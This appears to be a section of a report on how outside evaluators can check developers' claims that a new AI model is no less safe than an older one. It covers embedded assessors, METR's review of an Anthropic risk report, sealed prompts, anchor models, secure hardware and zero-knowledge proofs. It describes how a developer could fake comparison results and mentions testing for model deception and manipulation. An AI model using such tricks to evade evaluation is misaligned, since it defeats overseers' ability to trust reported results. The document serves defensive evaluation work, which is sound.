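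The fourth assessor, Transluce, will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the aim is to find out how well those tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. None of the four assessors' tasks compares a new model with its reference, but Transluce's could help readers judge whether OpenAI's tests would detect a difference between the two models.

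OpenAI's terms for Apollo are more restrictive than Anthropic's terms for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

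Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. Under the conditions he quotes from Apollo, it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

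A comparator test needs less access to the developer's internal information than an accident investigation does, because two model snapshots, a set of prompts and the right settings are enough to produce a result. Staff interviews and internal messages still matter because they could reveal comparisons the developer ran and didn't publish.

Outside testers' right to publish matters at least as much as their access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), outside testers of GPT-5 could publish freely about tests they ran on the released model, but needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release. Under these terms, a comparison with an unreleased reference model would need approval.

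Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the most severe risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Even a good comparison of two finished models would miss those risks because it comes too late.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

An evaluator can also read the developer's evidence without running either model, as METR did with one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026). In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, "or a less capable Anthropic model", posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The claim about less capable models is a comparator claim, with Opus 4.6 as the reference.

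Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Anthropic gave a small METR team the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for signs that AI research was speeding up. The team also used confidential material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

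The lowest probability an employee could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, though only the 1% estimate supports a rating of "very low".

Five of the 16 employees had initially given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the others hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied more risk. It also criticised the survey's title and headings, which could nudge staff towards a reassuring answer.

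Another of METR's objections didn't depend on secret material. AI could speed up research enormously before automating all of it, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction. The danger could therefore exist even if AI can't fully automate research.

METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate and that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. But it agreed with the rating because of evidence from after the model's release. METR had run its own evaluation of Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research.

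That was a reasonable way to reach a conclusion, but it worked only because Opus 4.6 was publicly available. If the claim had been about a model that never left the company, there would have been no public record to make up for a weak survey. A comparison with a restricted reference model has the same problem, but only for the reference model.

The review took about nine weeks, from March 6 to publication on May 8, slightly longer than the gap between Anthropic's recent Opus releases. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but allowed it without redactions. METR has since reviewed two sections of the August risk report.

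Reading documents takes less work than testing and can expose faults that no test would, such as the miscounted employee, but it can't produce a new result for either model. If a reviewer finds that a developer's comparison used too few prompts, somebody still has to run more.

### Preserved snapshots with a published fingerprint

Doubts sometimes arise only after the developer has withdrawn the old model. To allow a test then, the developer can store the snapshot and publish its cryptographic fingerprint on the day of release. A fingerprint is a short string computed from a file, 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256 system. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights.

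Years later, an evaluator working under the developer's supervision can compute the stored model file's fingerprint again. If it matches the original, the file is the one the developer named at release, so the developer can't quietly substitute a worse version to make its new model look good. The developer should also store and fingerprint the system prompt, the classifiers and the software that ran the model.

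Storing a reference model is cheap. One with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it would take about 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but only for the days the test lasts. Anthropic has already promised to keep the weights of its public models, so publishing fingerprints of them would add almost nothing to its costs.

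A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the stored file is the model customers used. To check that, outsiders can save a few thousand answers from the public service while it is still running, then test whether the stored model answers in the same way. A fingerprint also doesn't oblige the developer to give anyone access to the stored model. That would take a contract or a law, like the one that lets generic drug makers buy samples of the original drug.

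### Sealed prompts

If the developer won't admit evaluators, an outsider can send prompts for the developer to run. The outsider writes the prompts after both models have finished training and publishes a fingerprint of the full prompt file before sending it. The developer then runs both models on the file and returns every answer within a short deadline, and the outsider grades the answers.

Publishing the fingerprint prevents the outsider from dropping awkward prompts after seeing the results. The developer no longer chooses the prompts, and neither model can have seen them in training. Using unseen prompts matters more as developers disclose less. Simula found that Anthropic had stopped reporting certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data.

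The main weakness is that the developer controls the answers. The developer could make Heron 1 look less safe by asking it every question twice and returning the worse answer. If Heron 1 gives harmful answers 5% of the time, independently on each try, its rate would appear to be 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). Heron 2 could then give harmful answers 9% of the time and still appear safer.

Outsiders can check Heron 2's answers by putting the same prompts to the public version, if it has the same safeguards. They can't check Heron 1's answers this way, and those are the ones the developer would have a motive to tamper with. A short deadline makes it harder to edit answers by hand but doesn't prevent a trick like this one.

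Sealed prompts are still a large improvement for very little money. With 4,000 prompts, two models and 1,000 tokens per answer, the developer has to generate 8 million tokens, which costs $800 even at $100 per million. Writing the prompts costs more. At ten minutes each, 4,000 prompts take one person about 17 weeks, and the developer has seen them all after one use.

### A public model as a common yardstick

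The outsider and the developer can also each run half of the comparison, using a third model that both of them have. An open-weight model is ideal for this because anyone can keep a copy of it forever. The outsider compares the new model with this anchor, and the developer publishes how the reference model did against the same anchor. The estimated difference between the two models is:

(new − anchor) − (ref − anchor)

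Suppose the outsider finds harmful answers in 6% of cases for Heron 2 and 11% for the open model, while the developer reports 4.5% for Heron 1 and 10% for the open model. Heron 2's rate is 5 points below the open model's, and Heron 1's is 5.5 points below, so Heron 2 is an estimated 0.5 points worse than Heron 1. Comparing 6% with 4.5% directly would put the gap at 1.5 points, but the open model's scores suggest that the outsider's test was about a point harsher.

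Medical statisticians use the same method, called an adjusted indirect comparison, when no trial has tested two drugs against each other. It costs precision. If each difference has a standard error of 1 point and the two tests are independent, the combined standard error is:

√(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points

The 95% interval then extends about 2.8 points either side of the estimate instead of 2. In the example, it runs from 2.3 points better to 3.3 points worse, which is too wide to support a 1-point margin. Both tests would need twice as many prompts to bring the combined error back down to 1 point.

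The calculation also assumes that the two tests match, or at least that any mismatch adds the same number of points to every model's score. That can easily be false. Suppose Heron 1 and Heron 2 are equally safe, but the outsider's grader flags twice as many answers from every model as the developer's does. The developer reports 4.5% for Heron 1 and 10% for the open model, a gap of 5.5 points. The outsider finds 9% for Heron 2 and 20% for the open model, a gap of 11 points. Subtraction therefore makes Heron 2 look 5.5 points safer than Heron 1. Ratios give the right answer here, since both Herons score 0.45 times the open model's rate, but they would fail if the outsider's test really did add a fixed number of points.

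Matching the conditions is harder when models use tools. OpenAI notes that the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory during a task, can affect how well the model keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A harness that suits Heron 2 better than the open model would distort the outsider's half of the comparison. So the developer has to publish the harness along with the prompts and the grader.

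If the developer also runs its test on an open model, outsiders can repeat that test exactly. If the developer reported 10% for the open model and several outsiders also get 10%, the test probably works as described. Outsiders still have to take the developer's word for the result from Heron 1, the reference model.

### Testing whether a service runs the stated model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin used a statistical test to compare Llama services with a trusted copy of the model. Outsiders can adapt this test to a closed model by using answers saved on release day in place of the trusted copy, to find out whether the service has changed since.

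The test needs only ordinary API access and a few thousand answers. It can detect that something changed, but not whether the change affected safety. A harmless change in writing style could produce a positive result.

Small or deliberate substitutions are hard to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's answers had difficulty detecting compressed copies of the same model and services that switched between models at random. Switching is hard to detect partly because it dilutes the difference between the models. If a service sends one request in 20 to a different model, any difference in the average answer shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and a test that compares averages needs about 400 times as many answers to find it.

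### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip signs a statement containing the fingerprint of whatever it ran. To check a "no worse than" claim, the developer would load both models in encrypted form, and the outsider would load encrypted prompts and a grader. The chip would then output two scores and its signature. The outsider could compare the models without seeing their weights, and could reuse the prompts on the next model because the developer never sees them.

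*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on an open Llama 3.1 model. A leading commercial model would need many sealed processors working together, which is slower and harder to secure.

Everyone also has to trust the chip. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, but the party with a motive to forge a result may own it. A neutral data centre would be a better place for the test.

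A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. It lets someone prove a mathematical statement without revealing the secret behind it. Here, the statement would be "the model with this fingerprint produces this answer to this prompt", and the secret would be the weights. Anyone can verify the proof with a short calculation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) shows how to combine such proofs into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a stated score, though mostly with small models.

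Proofs for larger models are possible but slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes per answer, 8,000 answers would take 2,000 hours. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, a model 100 times larger would need about a day per answer.

Spot checks would greatly reduce the work. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of all 8,000 answers, so that it can't change them later, and the outsider then picks 300 at random for proof. If the developer has faked 1% of the answers, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But 1% is 80 answers, which could raise Heron 1's harmful rate by 2 points if they were all its answers. Catching smaller frauds with the same probability takes more proofs.

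Proving that a computation was done correctly doesn't show that the test was good. A developer could prove that both its models gave harmless answers to 4,000 requests for recipes, which wouldn't show how either model responds to dangerous requests. The proof also covers only the model with that fingerprint, which may not be the one customers get, and excludes any classifiers the developer left out of the computation.

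### A worked protocol for one claim

These methods work better together. Suppose the developer of Heron 2 claims that the model gives harmful answers to requests for help with fraud at most 1 percentage point more often than Heron 1's January snapshot, when both are tested in single-question chats without outside safeguards. An evaluator and the developer could check the claim as follows.

1. The developer publishes the claim, the margin and the fingerprints of both snapshots. It states that the claim fails if the lower end of the 95% interval for the worsening is above 1 point, passes if the upper end is below 1 point, and is otherwise unproven.
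2. The evaluator writes 4,000 unrelated requests and a set of grading rules, and publishes a fingerprint of the file. If the two Herons are equally safe and disagree on about 4% of the requests, a test of this size has roughly an 88% chance of passing.
3. Before the main test, the evaluator confirms that the grader can detect a known worsening of 2 points, using a deliberately weakened mixture of answers as a positive control.
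4. Working at the developer's offices, the evaluator checks the fingerprints and runs Heron 1, Heron 2 and an open-weight model on the same requests, with one attempt each. Technical failures stay in the record.
5. Graders mark the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.
6. The evaluator publishes the result whatever it is, along with anything the developer refused to provide.

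OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sensibly asks evaluators to disclose the system they tested, its tools and harness, the methods and resources they used to draw out its abilities, and how they checked the results.

Suppose the grades for the 4,000 requests come out like this:

| | Heron 1 harmful | Heron 1 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Heron 2 harmful | 120 | 88 |
| Heron 2 harmless | 80 | 3,712 |

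Heron 1 gave 200 harmful answers (5.0%) and Heron 2 gave 208 (5.2%), so the new model did 0.2 points worse. Because the two models failed on many of the same requests, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.4 points better to 0.8 points worse, and the claim passes the test. A reader who had only the two totals would get an interval reaching 1.2 points worse and could not confirm the claim with the same test.

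The evaluator should therefore publish each request with its topic and the grade for each of the three models. It can withhold the text of answers that would help a fraudster and show them to a second evaluator instead. Anyone can download the open-weight model, run the published requests on it and check its grades. Readers can also compare the topics of the 88 requests that only Heron 2 failed with those of the 80 that only Heron 1 failed. If 40 of the 88 concern scams against elderly people but only 5 of the 80 do, Heron 2 has become worse at refusing that kind of fraud, even though it passed the test for fraud as a whole.
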